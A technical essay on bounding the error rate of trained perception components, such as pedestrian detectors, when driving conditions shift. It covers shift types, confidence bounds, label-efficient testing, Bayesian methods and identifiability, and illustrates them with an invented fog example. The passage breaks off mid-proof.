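# Bounding the error rate of a learned perception component in conditions where its accuracy is unknown

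## What is being bounded, and why it cannot simply be measured

A perception component turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings that the rest of a system can act on. In an automated car, it may take a camera image and return the label "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", boxes around the people in view, or an estimate of the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. Engineers rarely write such components by hand, because nobody can write rules that fully describe what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Instead, they train a model on labelled examples and then count its mistakes on a test set of labelled examples not used in training.

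That count holds for the conditions in which the test images were collected. The car then drives in other weather, in another town or with another camera. Images from those conditions are plentiful, but nobody has labelled what they show, so the mistakes can't be counted. This gap matters to regulators as well as engineers. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, is examining how Tesla's driving software behaves when visibility drops (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

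### What counts as an error

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the perception task from the component that performs it. The task is the rule that gives every input its correct output, and the component is a trained function that approximates the rule. A misperception is an input on which the two differ. How often misperceptions happen depends on which inputs the component receives, so defining their rate also requires the probability of each input occurring while the vehicle is in its operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker declares it fit to operate.

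Write f for the component, x for an input, y for its correct label and D for a distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. The error rate is then

err(D) = P[f(x) ≠ y], for a pair (x, y) from D.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, define the same quantity as an expectation. Each possible input scores 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if not, and the error rate is the average of these scores, weighted by the probability that each input comes next in use. The error rate therefore depends on both the component and the distribution of inputs, so the same classifier can have different error rates in June and November.

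An image may not determine its correct label. A foggy street can produce the same grey picture whether or not there is a pedestrian in it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows for this by giving each input a probability for every label instead of a single true label. Where such pictures occur, even the best possible component has an error rate above zero.

The error rate combines misses, where the component fails to detect a pedestrian, and false alarms, where it detects one who is not there. If one image in twenty contains a pedestrian, a component that always outputs "no pedestrian" has an error rate of 5% but misses every pedestrian. Zhao and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where reading red as green is dangerous but reading green as red only reduces performance. The miss rate is the error rate on images that contain a pedestrian, so calculating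 it for new conditions requires knowing which images those are.

Detectors that draw boxes also need a rule for matching boxes to pedestrians. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a box can count as a hit if the area it shares with a true box is at least half the area the two cover together. A pedestrian without a matching box is a miss, and a box without a pedestrian is a false alarm. Evaluators usually divide misses by the number of pedestrians and false alarms by the number of images. The choice of denominator matters because a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians, independently of one another, misses at least one in about 30% of images that show seven people, but in only 5% of images that show one. Testing on cropped windows, each with one pedestrian or none, can also mislead. Error rates per window can fail to predict error rates per image, according to *Effective Pedestrian Detection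 Using Center-symmetric Local Binary/Trinary Patterns* (2010), partly because cropped windows leave out detections at the wrong scale or position.

The measured miss rate also depends on which pedestrians the evaluators count. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) report that one detector has an average miss rate of 8.7% on the usual benchmark subset and 32.6% on heavily hidden pedestrians. The usual subset can even leave out a person standing directly in front of the car. They propose a separate count for clearly visible people within about 22 metres, the distance an emergency-braking system needs at 30 km/h. Salay and colleagues define patterns of error over time, such as a miss within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames of a drive, because it can take several wrong frames in a row to cause a crash. Most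 of the statistical methods deal with a simpler case, in which each input has one label that is either right or wrong.

### How new conditions differ from old ones

The labelled test set is drawn from the source distribution, S, and the new conditions are the target distribution, T. The test set can be used to estimate err(S), the component's error rate on S. Whoever is responsible for the car needs to know err(T), but has inputs from T with few or no labels.

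Any distribution over inputs and labels factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y). The standard types of shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives formulas for, differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

**Covariate shift** changes P(x) but not P(y | x). A car that moves from an inland town to a coast road meets more fog, but the probability that any given picture shows a pedestrian stays the same. The mix of inputs can also change within one region. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), road-test data from different weeks differed in the number of U-turns, how often large vehicles cut in, and temporary road changes that made the car slow down. When only the proportions of known groups change, such as clear and foggy images, the change is called sub-population shift. It is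 a special case of covariate shift when the input reveals its group, as a picture usually reveals the weather.

**Label shift** changes P(y) but not P(x | y). Outside a school, more images contain pedestrians at closing time than in mid-morning, though each pedestrian looks much the same. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) links label shift to cases in which the label causes the input, as objects cause sensor readings. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) stays fixed, but label shift changes it for ambiguous images. For example, a blurred upright shape at the kerb is more likely to be a child at closing time than in mid-morning.

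**Concept shift** changes P(y | x). One country's labelling guide might count a person on an electric scooter as a pedestrian while another's might not, so the same picture would have two correct labels. Hardware can have a similar effect. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2019) reports that a camera outside the windscreen gathered dew in fog very soon after the car set off, which badly blurred the images. A smooth grey image might nearly always mean an empty road when the lens is dry, but could hide a person when it is wet. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest type for any learned model, because the change lies outside any data the model could have learned from.

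The target may also contain **new classes**, objects that the source labels do not cover. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a dataset of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, labels 19 classes and excludes all other objects from the evaluation, so a score on it would not include mistakes about a loose horse, for example. For a yes-or-no pedestrian classifier, a new object still belongs to an existing class. A delivery robot on the pavement counts as "no pedestrian", but the test set may not have contained anything like it.

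**Loss of support** is more drastic: some target inputs may lie outside the source distribution's support, the set of inputs that can occur under it. Fog, for example, begins by definition when visibility falls below 1 km. In the optical model that Dai and colleagues use, a fraction exp(−βℓ) of the light from an object at distance ℓ reaches the camera, and grey light from the fog makes up the rest. β is the density of the fog, and visibility is about 3/β. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, the fraction is 86% at a visibility of 1 km, 37% at 150 metres and 5% at 50 metres. If a test set contains only light fog, it has no labelled images comparable to one in which only 5% of the pedestrian's light reaches the camera.

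Real weather seldom changes only one thing. Dai and colleagues counted 0.7 people per image in their dense-fog test images, against 7.0 in Cityscapes, a widely used set of clear-weather street scenes. The images also come from different places, but Dai and colleagues find it unsurprising that dense fog reduces traffic. So pedestrians differed in both frequency and appearance. If the detector missed the same fraction of pedestrians in both sets, the lower frequency alone would cut the number of misses per image tenfold, which could be mistaken for better detection in fog.

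### Why the labels are missing

Labelling images is slow, especially when they were taken in bad weather. A person takes about 90 minutes to label a Cityscapes image, according to *Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2022). Sakaridis and colleagues needed an average of 3.3 hours for each of their 4,006 images, or about 13,000 hours in total. That time was spent assigning every pixel to a class, and answering a yes-or-no question about pedestrians takes far less time.

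Annotators may also be unable to see what is in an image taken in thick fog, and more money does not remove this difficulty. The ACDC annotators first labelled what they could make out, then went back over each image with the video and a clear-weather picture of the same spot. The clear-weather picture shows where the kerb is, but not whether anybody was standing on it in the fog, because it was taken on another day.

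Bad conditions are also rare in the data. Dai and colleagues found on the order of 10 foggy images in Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 25,000 street images designed to include adverse conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues counted 174 labelled fog images across seven earlier adverse-weather datasets, and added 1,000 more. Of the 174, 101 came from a dataset in which most images show fairly light fog.

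Some conditions also lie in the future, such as next winter, a town where the car has never driven, or a camera that the supplier has yet to deliver. Labels for these conditions can only come later, if at all. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the same delay in commercial models, where a loan default comes to light months after the lending decision. The problem can be worse in driving, because a car that overlooks a pedestrian and happens to pass safely may leave no sign of its mistake.

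### Estimates and bounds

An estimate of err(T), such as the ordinary test score, is a best guess and may be too low. Zhao and colleagues point out that the test score relies on a test set that represents the inputs met in use, and that test sets may not do so in practice because developers like to collect balanced data, with enough examples of every category.

A bound is a number U guaranteed to satisfy P[err(T) > U] ≤ α if the method's assumptions hold. The analyst chooses α in advance, often 5%. The true error rate, err(T), is fixed but unknown, and the probability comes from which images ended up in the sample. A bound of 100% is always correct but useless, and bounds close to it are usually called vacuous.

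The test images may by chance be easier than the distribution they came from, which can make the bound U lower than the true error rate. If many analysts repeated the method with fresh samples, at most a fraction α of them would get a bound that is too low.

A bound can also fail because an assumption is false, and α does not cover that risk. A larger test set does not help, since it only tightens the bound around the wrong number. In one experiment, Leest and colleagues estimated the F1 score (a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1) of a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. A method that assumes covariate shift was off by 0.01 on average when the mix of customers changed. It was off by 0.16 when the activity records of a random half of the customers were set to zero, as a broken data pipeline would do, which is worse than the 0.09 from assuming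 that nothing had changed. A method designed for distorted records was off by 0.05 for the broken pipeline and 0.41 for the changed mix. The experiment tested estimates about customers, not bounds about cameras, but the same problem applies to bounds, because a confidence level attached to either method would have looked the same in both cases.

Bounding the target error requires some assumption about how the target differs from the source. Without one, the problem is ill-posed, as *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) notes, and *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that the same data can fit two different target error rates. Researchers can still test a method on many shifts for which they have labels and report its validity rate, the share of those shifts in which the true error did not exceed the stated bound. A high validity rate is good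 evidence that the method's bounds will hold on similar shifts, but weaker evidence that they will hold on others.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented, and each method uses the same ones so that the answers can be compared. A classifier labels each camera image as a whole, either "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and a wrong label counts as one error whether it is a miss or a false alarm. The test set has 10,000 labelled images, nearly all from clear weather. The operator then uses the classifier on a coastal route and collects 5,000 images, each with a weather record but no record of whether it shows a pedestrian.

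| Weather (all figures invented) | Test images | Errors | Error rate | Coastal route | Dense-fog variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,500 | 142 | 1.5% | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Light fog | 500 | 58 | 11.6% | 3,500 | 3,150 |
| Dense fog | 0 | none counted | unknown | 0 | 500 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Fog makes up 5% of the test set but 70% of the route, and the classifier errs nearly eight times as often in fog as in clear weather, so 2.0% is likely to be far too low an estimate of its error rate on the coast. The size of the underestimate depends on whether light fog by the sea resembles the light fog in the test set, which the table doesn't show.

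In the variant, 10% of the route's images show dense fog, and the other 90% keep the mix of 30% clear and 70% light fog. The test set contains no images of dense fog, so the counts in the table fit equally well whether the classifier is right or wrong on nearly all of the route's 500 dense-fog images.

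## What a count of errors on labelled images proves

The hypothetical classifier made 200 errors on 10,000 test images, a rate of 2.0%. Another 10,000 images from the same conditions would give a slightly different count, so 2.0% is only an estimate of err(S), the true error rate on the source distribution. Elementary statistics can bound the uncertainty in this estimate without any knowledge of how the classifier works.

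### Errors as coin flips

Suppose each test image is an independent draw from S. Each image then has the same probability p = err(S) of producing an error, and the test amounts to n flips of a coin that lands on "error" with probability p. The number of errors, K, follows the binomial distribution:

P[K ≤ k] = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k.

A higher p makes a low count less likely. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of p at which the probability of seeing k errors or fewer falls to α. For 200 errors in 10,000 and α = 5%, that value is about 2.25%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in twenty would produce 200 errors or fewer. The bound falls below the true rate only when the count is in the lowest 5% of the distribution for that rate, so it meets the definition of a bound without approximation.

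Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder bound that needs no computer. Write p̂ for the measured rate k/n. For any s > 0,

P[p − p̂ ≥ t] ≤ exp(−snt) · E[exp(sn(p − p̂))] ≤ exp(−snt + ns²/8).

The first step is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average. The second uses independence to split the expectation into n factors, each of which is at most exp(s²/8) for any score between 0 and 1. Choosing s = 4t makes the right-hand side as small as possible, exp(−2nt²), and setting that equal to α gives

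U = p̂ + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

For the test set the margin is √(2.996 / 20,000), or 1.2 percentage points, so U is about 3.2%. The margin is wider than Clopper-Pearson's because it is the same for every error rate, including 50%, where the number of errors varies much more than it does near 2%. However, Hoeffding's bound also works for scores that are not simply right or wrong, such as the fraction of pedestrians that a detector misses in an image.

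Smaller samples give looser bounds. For the 500 test images of light fog alone, 58 errors give a measured error rate of 11.6% and a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of about 14.2%. All of these bounds hold for the test conditions, not for the coastal route.

### Zero errors and very rare ones

When a test finds no errors, the binomial sum has a single term, and the upper bound U is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = α. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so U ≈ ln(1/α)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(20) is 2.996, so zero errors in n images bound the error rate at about 3/n, which is called the **rule of three**. Three hundred images without an error bound it at 1%. With no images, as for dense fog in the invented test set, (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for every p below 1 and never falls to 5%, so the bound is 100%.

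To support a claim of one error in a million, the classifier would have to get three million labelled images right without a mistake. A single error raises the requirement to 4.7 million, and two raise it to 6.3 million. Hoeffding's bound would require 1.5 trillion images even with no errors, because its margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. Labelling three million images at five seconds each takes about 4,200 hours. Even a component that met the target would get a frame wrong about once in every 28 hours of driving, if its camera took ten frames a second.

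*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same algebra to whole cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, then n miles without a death give confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ that a car is at least that reliable, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). With C = 95% and R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

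That is the most favourable case. Measuring the same death rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds if the claim is true, takes about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet. If the fleet is only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion miles. The rates of more frequent events are much easier to bound. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough to show that a car crashes no more often than human drivers do.

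Fleets have grown since 2015, when Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Company figures given by IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, total about 39 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, a seventh of the 275 million. But the miles can be counted together only if the car stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that the testing behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software, and Kalra and Paddock expect developers to change the car during a long test.

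### What breaks the count

**Dependent frames.** Test images often come from video. If a detector misses a pedestrian behind a parked van, it will probably miss her again a tenth of a second later, so twenty frames of that scene are closer to one coin flip than to twenty. For scenes of m frames whose errors have correlation ρ, the usual correction from survey sampling is an effective sample size of

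n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The invented example treats its images as independent. If they came from 500 scenes of 20 frames each, with ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 images would be equivalent to about 950 independent ones, and the Clopper-Pearson bound would rise from 2.25% to about 2.9%. If the component got either every frame in a scene right or every frame wrong, it would fail on 10 of the 500 scenes, and the bound would be 3.4%.

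The correlation ρ is itself an estimate, so the corrected figure is no longer an exact bound. Averaging the errors within each scene and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 500 averages avoids estimating ρ and gives a bound of 7.5%. This bound is valid for any correlation within scenes of equal length, but it assumes that the scenes are independent of each other, which is doubtful if half of them come from one rainy afternoon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the dependence as a second unknown. Its model includes both the probability that a run of the system fails and the probability that the next run fails when the last one did.

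**Label errors.** The count measures how often the classifier disagrees with the annotators. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the true error rate can differ from the measured one by as much as η in either direction. With 1% wrong labels and a measured error rate of 2.0%, the classifier's true rate could be anything from 1% to 3%. If annotators make mistakes at random, most of the mistakes fall on images that the classifier got right, so the measured rate is too high. The dangerous case is a pedestrian so well hidden that both the annotator and the classifier miss her, because the image is then counted as correct. If one label in a thousand is wrong, no count can support a claimed error rate of one in a million.

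Wrong labels can be common. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed the 40,000 test pages of a well-known set of scanned documents and found 4,317 wrong labels and 402 uncertain ones, 11.8% in all. Confident learning, which uses a trained model's predictions to flag suspicious labels, missed most of them and underestimated the rate by a factor of two to six. The most accurate of the eleven models tested gave the lowest estimate, 2.0%, and found only about a tenth of the wrong labels. Document categories are probably harder to agree on than pedestrians, so the 11.8% may not carry over to street scenes, but the result is a reason to have people recheck a sample of labels.

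**Repeated use.** The binomial argument assumes that the developers fixed the classifier before they looked at the test set. If they test 100 versions and keep the best, its score is partly luck. They can correct for this by dividing α by 100, which keeps the chance of even one misleading bound below 5%. The Clopper-Pearson bound for 200 errors then rises only to about 2.5%.

The bound gets worse when developers adjust each version after seeing the last score, because the correction must cover every version they might have produced. Even if developers learn only whether the new version beat the old one in each of 100 rounds, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and Hoeffding's bound rises to 8.0%. This is a worst case, and the replication of ImageNet's test set suggests that the harm in practice is much smaller.

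### Labels from the new conditions

The same count can be used to bound err(T) if the labelled images are a random sample from the target. Suppose the operator picks 500 of the 5,000 coastal images at random, has them labelled, and finds 43 errors (these figures are invented too). The estimate is 8.6%, and the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 11%. This bound requires no assumption about how the coast differs from the test conditions. In the dense-fog variant, about 50 of the 500 images would show dense fog, and the bound would cover them too, if annotators can tell what is in them.

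The operator can get a tighter figure from 500 labels, or the same figure for less money, with **stratified sampling**, which divides the images into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. The estimate is most precise when each group receives labels in proportion to W√(e(1 − e)), where W is its share of the images and e its expected error rate. If the test set's error rates are used as a guess for e, about 430 of the 500 labels should go to light fog. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but still valid. The gain is small, equivalent to about 13% fewer labels, because fog is a weak predictor of whether the classifier got an image wrong. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that groups images by the model's confidence instead, which saves more labels if the confidence separates right answers from wrong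 ones.

**Active testing** takes this down to single images. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, label images one at a time and pick those on which they expect the largest loss. Picking hard images makes the model look worse than it is, so they correct with weights. If q is the probability of choosing the image labelled at step m, out of N images and a budget of M labels, its loss gets the weight

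v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

When M is small next to N, the weight is close to the uniform probability divided by q, so an image ten times as likely to be picked counts about a tenth as much. The weighted average is right on average for any q that gives every image a chance of being picked, but its precision depends on q. If q were proportional to the true loss, a single label would give the exact answer, but setting q that way would require already knowing the labels. Kossen and colleagues therefore predict the loss with a second model, the surrogate, which is usually a group of separately trained networks.

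On simpler image sets, this took about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, about half as many. But choosing images by the tested network's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling in an experiment with only 250 training images. If the network makes a confident error, such as overlooking a pedestrian, that image gets a tiny q. The image will seldom be picked, and when it is, its huge weight makes the estimate jump.

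Later results are mixed. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) found that random sampling beat the 2021 method on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. In *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026), active testing with 60 labels had a larger typical error than random sampling on CIFAR-100 (0.075 against 0.055) and a slightly smaller one on ImageNet (0.042 against 0.049). An operator can't count on active testing to save labels without a surrogate that predicts the losses well in the new conditions.

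**Prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, also uses a second model, but to supply provisional labels for every image. Let ℓ be 1 if the classifier disagrees with the true label and 0 if not, and let ℓ̃ be the same score against the second model's label. With N unlabelled and n labelled images, the estimate is

êrr = (1/N) Σ ℓ̃ (unlabelled images) + (1/n) Σ (ℓ − ℓ̃) (labelled images).

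The first term is what the error rate would be if the second model were always right. The second term, which *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the rectifier, corrects for the difference between that rate and the true one, as measured on the labelled images.

Suppose a large model, too slow to run in the car, labels the coastal images, and the classifier disagrees with it on 414 (9.2%) of the 4,500 images that have no human label. Among the 500 with human labels, the classifier and the large model are both wrong on 8, and the large model alone is wrong on 13. The rectifier is (8 − 13)/500 = −1.0 percentage point, so the estimated error rate is 9.2 − 1.0 = 8.2%. Its standard error is the square root of 0.0419/500 + 0.0835/4,500, or 1.0 point, where the numerators are the variances of the two kinds of score. The approximate 95% bound is 8.2 + 1.645 × 1.0, or 9.9%. With the 500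 human labels alone, the same approximation gives 10.7%, and reaching the same standard error without the large model would take about 270 more human labels.

A poor second model does not bias the result, because the rectifier removes its mistakes on average, but it can make the result less precise than ignoring the second model would. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues multiply the correction by a factor λ to limit this loss of precision. They expect λ = 1, the formula above, to help when the correlation between the two estimates exceeds about ½ (here it is about 0.75), and λ = ½ to help when it exceeds ¼. They also actively choose which images to label. With 500 labels, their combined method beat random sampling on both image sets, except with λ = 1 on Tiny-ImageNet, where it did no better.

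Those experiments used test images from the benchmarks' usual splits, not from new conditions. In fog, a second model trained on clear weather may fail on the same images as the classifier. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the method would no longer reduce the number of labels needed. The bounds are also approximate because they assume that averages follow a bell curve. That assumption is reasonable with 43 errors but not with two or three, where Clopper-Pearson on a plain random sample is safer.

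### Adding prior knowledge

A count of failures leaves out whatever else engineers know about a system. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior, which gives each possible failure rate x a probability before the test. It then multiplies each probability by xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, the likelihood of k failures in n miles, and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the probability that the rate is below some limit p, whereas classical confidence describes how often the method gives a wrong bound. With few or no failures, the Bayesian result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can justify that shape in full.

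Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) give in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, engineers supply a goal ε, their confidence θ that the system meets it, and a floor p_l that no system can beat, such as 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a tyre can always burst. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence. That prior has only two points. A probability of θ sits at a rate x₁ between p_l and ε, and the remaining 1 − θ sits at a worse rate x₃. Writing L(x) for the likelihood, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is below p is

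θL(x₁) / (θL(x₁) + (1 − θ)L(x₃)).

With no failures, the most pessimistic choice is x₁ = ε and x₃ just above p. Taking the human death rate as p and a goal a hundred times better, the formula gives these mileages for 95% confidence:

| Confidence in the goal before testing (θ) | Miles needed with no death | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 80% | 144 million | 1.63 billion |
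| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 95% | 0 | 1.49 billion |
| Classical bound, no prior | 275 million | 435 million |

A prior confidence of 90% cuts the required failure-free mileage to a quarter. At 95% no driving is necessary, because the prior already contains the conclusion. If a single death occurs, however, the car needs over three times the classical mileage, because the most pessimistic prior then puts x₁ at the floor. A death is almost impossible there, so it counts almost entirely as evidence for the bad rate.

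The method does not require engineers to justify the shape of the prior, but they must still justify θ. Zhao, Salako and colleagues would base θ on simulation, the record of similar systems and, above all, simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. A trained perception component on its own has no such support, so 90% confidence that its error rate is a hundred times lower than required would be hard to defend.

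They also extend the method to a car that moves to another country or receives a retrained component. The prior then covers the old and new failure rates jointly. Miles driven in the old conditions count as evidence about the new rate only as far as engineers can defend a belief about how the two rates relate, for instance that the new roads are less demanding.

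## Why some assumption about the shift is unavoidable

Every bound on err(T) so far has relied on labels from the new conditions. Without them, even unlimited labelled source images and unlabelled target images would not determine the error rate.

Suppose that in the dense-fog variant the classifier outputs "no pedestrian" on all 500 dense-fog images. It made no errors if the streets were empty and 500 if the fog hid a pedestrian in every image, and the images could be the same grey in both cases. Any number of errors in between is also possible, so the data fit any error rate in dense fog from 0 to 100%. Dense fog makes up a tenth of the variant, so the error rate for the whole route could differ by ten percentage points between two coasts that produce identical records.

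We know it is absurd to suppose that there is a pedestrian behind every grey picture because we know about streets. The images alone don't show this, so anyone who relies on it is making an assumption about the target.

### The identifiability result

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proves the general version. Suppose an analyst knows the full source distribution and exactly how often each input occurs in the target, so the only unknown is P_T(y | x), the probability of each label given an input in the new conditions. A quantity is identifiable if what the analyst knows and assumes allows only one value for it. The theorem is that the target error rate of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if P_T(y | x) is.

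If only one P_T(y | x) is possible, the analyst can calculate the probability that the classifier is wrong on each input and average it over the target inputs to get the error rate.

For the other direction, suppose two candidates remain. Let p(x) and p′(x) be the probability of a pedestrian in image x under each, and suppose they differ on some images that occur in the target. Now take a classifier that outputs "no pedestrian" wherever p is larger than p′, and "pedestrian" wherever p is smaller.

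- Where p > p′, the classifier errs if there is a pedestrian, which has probability p under one candidate and p′ under the other.
- Where p < p′, it errs if there is no pedestrian, which has probability 1 − p or 1 − p′.

In both places, an error is more likely under p than under p′, by |p − p′|. The two error rates therefore differ by the average of |p − p′| over the target inputs, which is greater than zero. Both candidates fit everything the analyst knows, so no calculation from that knowledge can give the right error rate in both cases.

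The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two candidates. For another classifier, the differences might cancel, so that its error rate is the same under both. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works for every classifier, but not a correct answer in a particular case. The theorem also means that measuring accuracy without labels is as hard as learning the task. Anyone who knows P_T(y | x) can build the best possible classifier for the new conditions by choosing the most probable label for each image.

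### One set of data, two error rates

Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough to determine P_T(y | x), but the two assumptions can give different values. The paper illustrates this with two bell curves but doesn't specify numbers, so the ones here are invented.

Suppose a single number x summarises each image. For images without a pedestrian, x follows a bell curve centred on 0, and for images with one, it follows a bell curve centred on 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. In the source, 90% of images have no pedestrian. The classifier outputs "pedestrian" when x is above 1. In the target, x follows an equal mixture of the two curves.

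Under label shift, each class has the same distribution of x as before, so the equal mixture means that half the target images contain a pedestrian. The classifier errs when x falls more than one standard deviation from its class mean toward the other class. This happens 15.9% of the time for either class, so the overall error rate is also 15.9%.

Under covariate shift, the probability of a pedestrian given x keeps its source value, 1/(1 + 9e^(2 − 2x)). Averaging the probability of an error over the target values of x gives an error rate of 26.0%. The two assumptions imply different probabilities for the same image. At x = 1.5, where the classifier outputs "pedestrian", the probability of a pedestrian is 73% under label shift but 23% under covariate shift.

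A method that gives the right answer under one assumption is therefore wrong by ten percentage points under the other. The paper concludes that no single method can work for every type of shift. Because of a sign error in the proof, it also claims that the two error rates differ for every classifier. In fact, they are equal if the classes are equally common in the source and the threshold lies halfway between the curves. The paper's conclusion still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

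Half the target images contain a pedestrian under label shift and only about a quarter under covariate shift, so a few dozen target labels would probably show which assumption is closer to the truth here, but no number of unlabelled images would. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, note that no statistical test can verify covariate shift, although most work on the problem assumes it. Even if covariate shift holds, it fixes the label probabilities only for inputs that can occur in the source, so those for dense fog are still undetermined.

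Some methods are supported by a long record of accurate estimates instead of a stated assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, argue that using such a method amounts to assuming that whatever made it work before will also hold for the next shift. This assumption is harder to check because nobody has written it down.

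### What a limit on the size of the shift buys

Engineers who cannot say exactly how conditions have changed may still be able to say by how much. Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong on input x, and suppose for now that it is the same in both places. Then

err(T) − err(S) = Σ e(x) [P_T(x) − P_S(x)], summed over all inputs.

Inputs that have become rarer contribute negative terms, and dropping them can only raise the total. Since e(x) is at most 1, replacing it with 1 can only raise the total further. What remains is the sum of P_T(x) − P_S(x) over the inputs that have become more common. This is the total-variation distance, TV, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T give to any set of inputs. So

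err(T) ≤ err(S) + TV(S, T).

If the labels also change, the bound needs a third term, the average change in the probability of a pedestrian given the image. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the bound with all three terms. It uses twice TV as its distance, but TV is enough for the argument.

Suppose that only the mix of weather changes on the coastal route, and that images and their labels keep the same distribution within each weather type. Fog rises from 5% of images to 70%, so the distance is 0.65 and the bound is 2% + 65% = 67%. Using twice the distance would give a bound of 132%. The 500 labelled coastal images gave a bound of about 11%.

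The bound is this high because it allows the classifier to be wrong on every extra foggy image. A tighter one uses the fact that errors are rare in the source. Let w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x), the ratio by which an input has become more or less common, and let ℓ be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The average of wℓ over the source is err(T), and the average of w is 1, so

err(T) − err(S) = E_S[(w − 1)(ℓ − err(S))].

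The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (w − 1)² is the chi-squared distance, χ², and the average of (ℓ − err(S))² is the variance of a coin flip, which gives

err(T) ≤ err(S) + √(χ² · err(S) · (1 − err(S))).

On the coast, w is 0.30/0.95 = 0.316 for clear images and 0.70/0.05 = 14 for fog. Then χ² = 0.95 × 0.684² + 0.05 × 13² = 8.9, and the bound is 0.02 + 2.98 × 0.14, or about 44%. The largest ratio gives an even tighter bound. No image is more than 14 times as common on the coast as in the test set, so the error rate there can be at most 14 × 2% = 28%. It would reach 28% if all 200 test errors had been in fog.

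These figures treat 2.0% as the exact source error rate. Using the Clopper-Pearson bound of 2.25% instead raises the chi-squared figure to 46% and the 28% figure to 31.5%, because the ratios multiply the uncertainty in the test count.

### A distance that classifiers can detect

The calculation was easy because the weather record has only three values. Distances between image distributions are much harder to measure. Two sets of photographs hardly ever share a picture, so their measured total-variation distance is 1 even if both come from the same street on the same day. Ben-David and colleagues therefore count only the differences between S and T that classifiers of a chosen type can detect.

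Let H be a class of classifiers, such as every network with a given design. Any two members of H disagree on some set of images. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs in H, between how often the pair disagrees on T and how often it disagrees on S. For every classifier h in H,

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The last term, λ, is the **joint error**. It is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single member of H can achieve. Call that member h*. The proof compares h with h* in three steps:

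1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so err_T(h) is at most err_T(h*) plus their disagreement on T.
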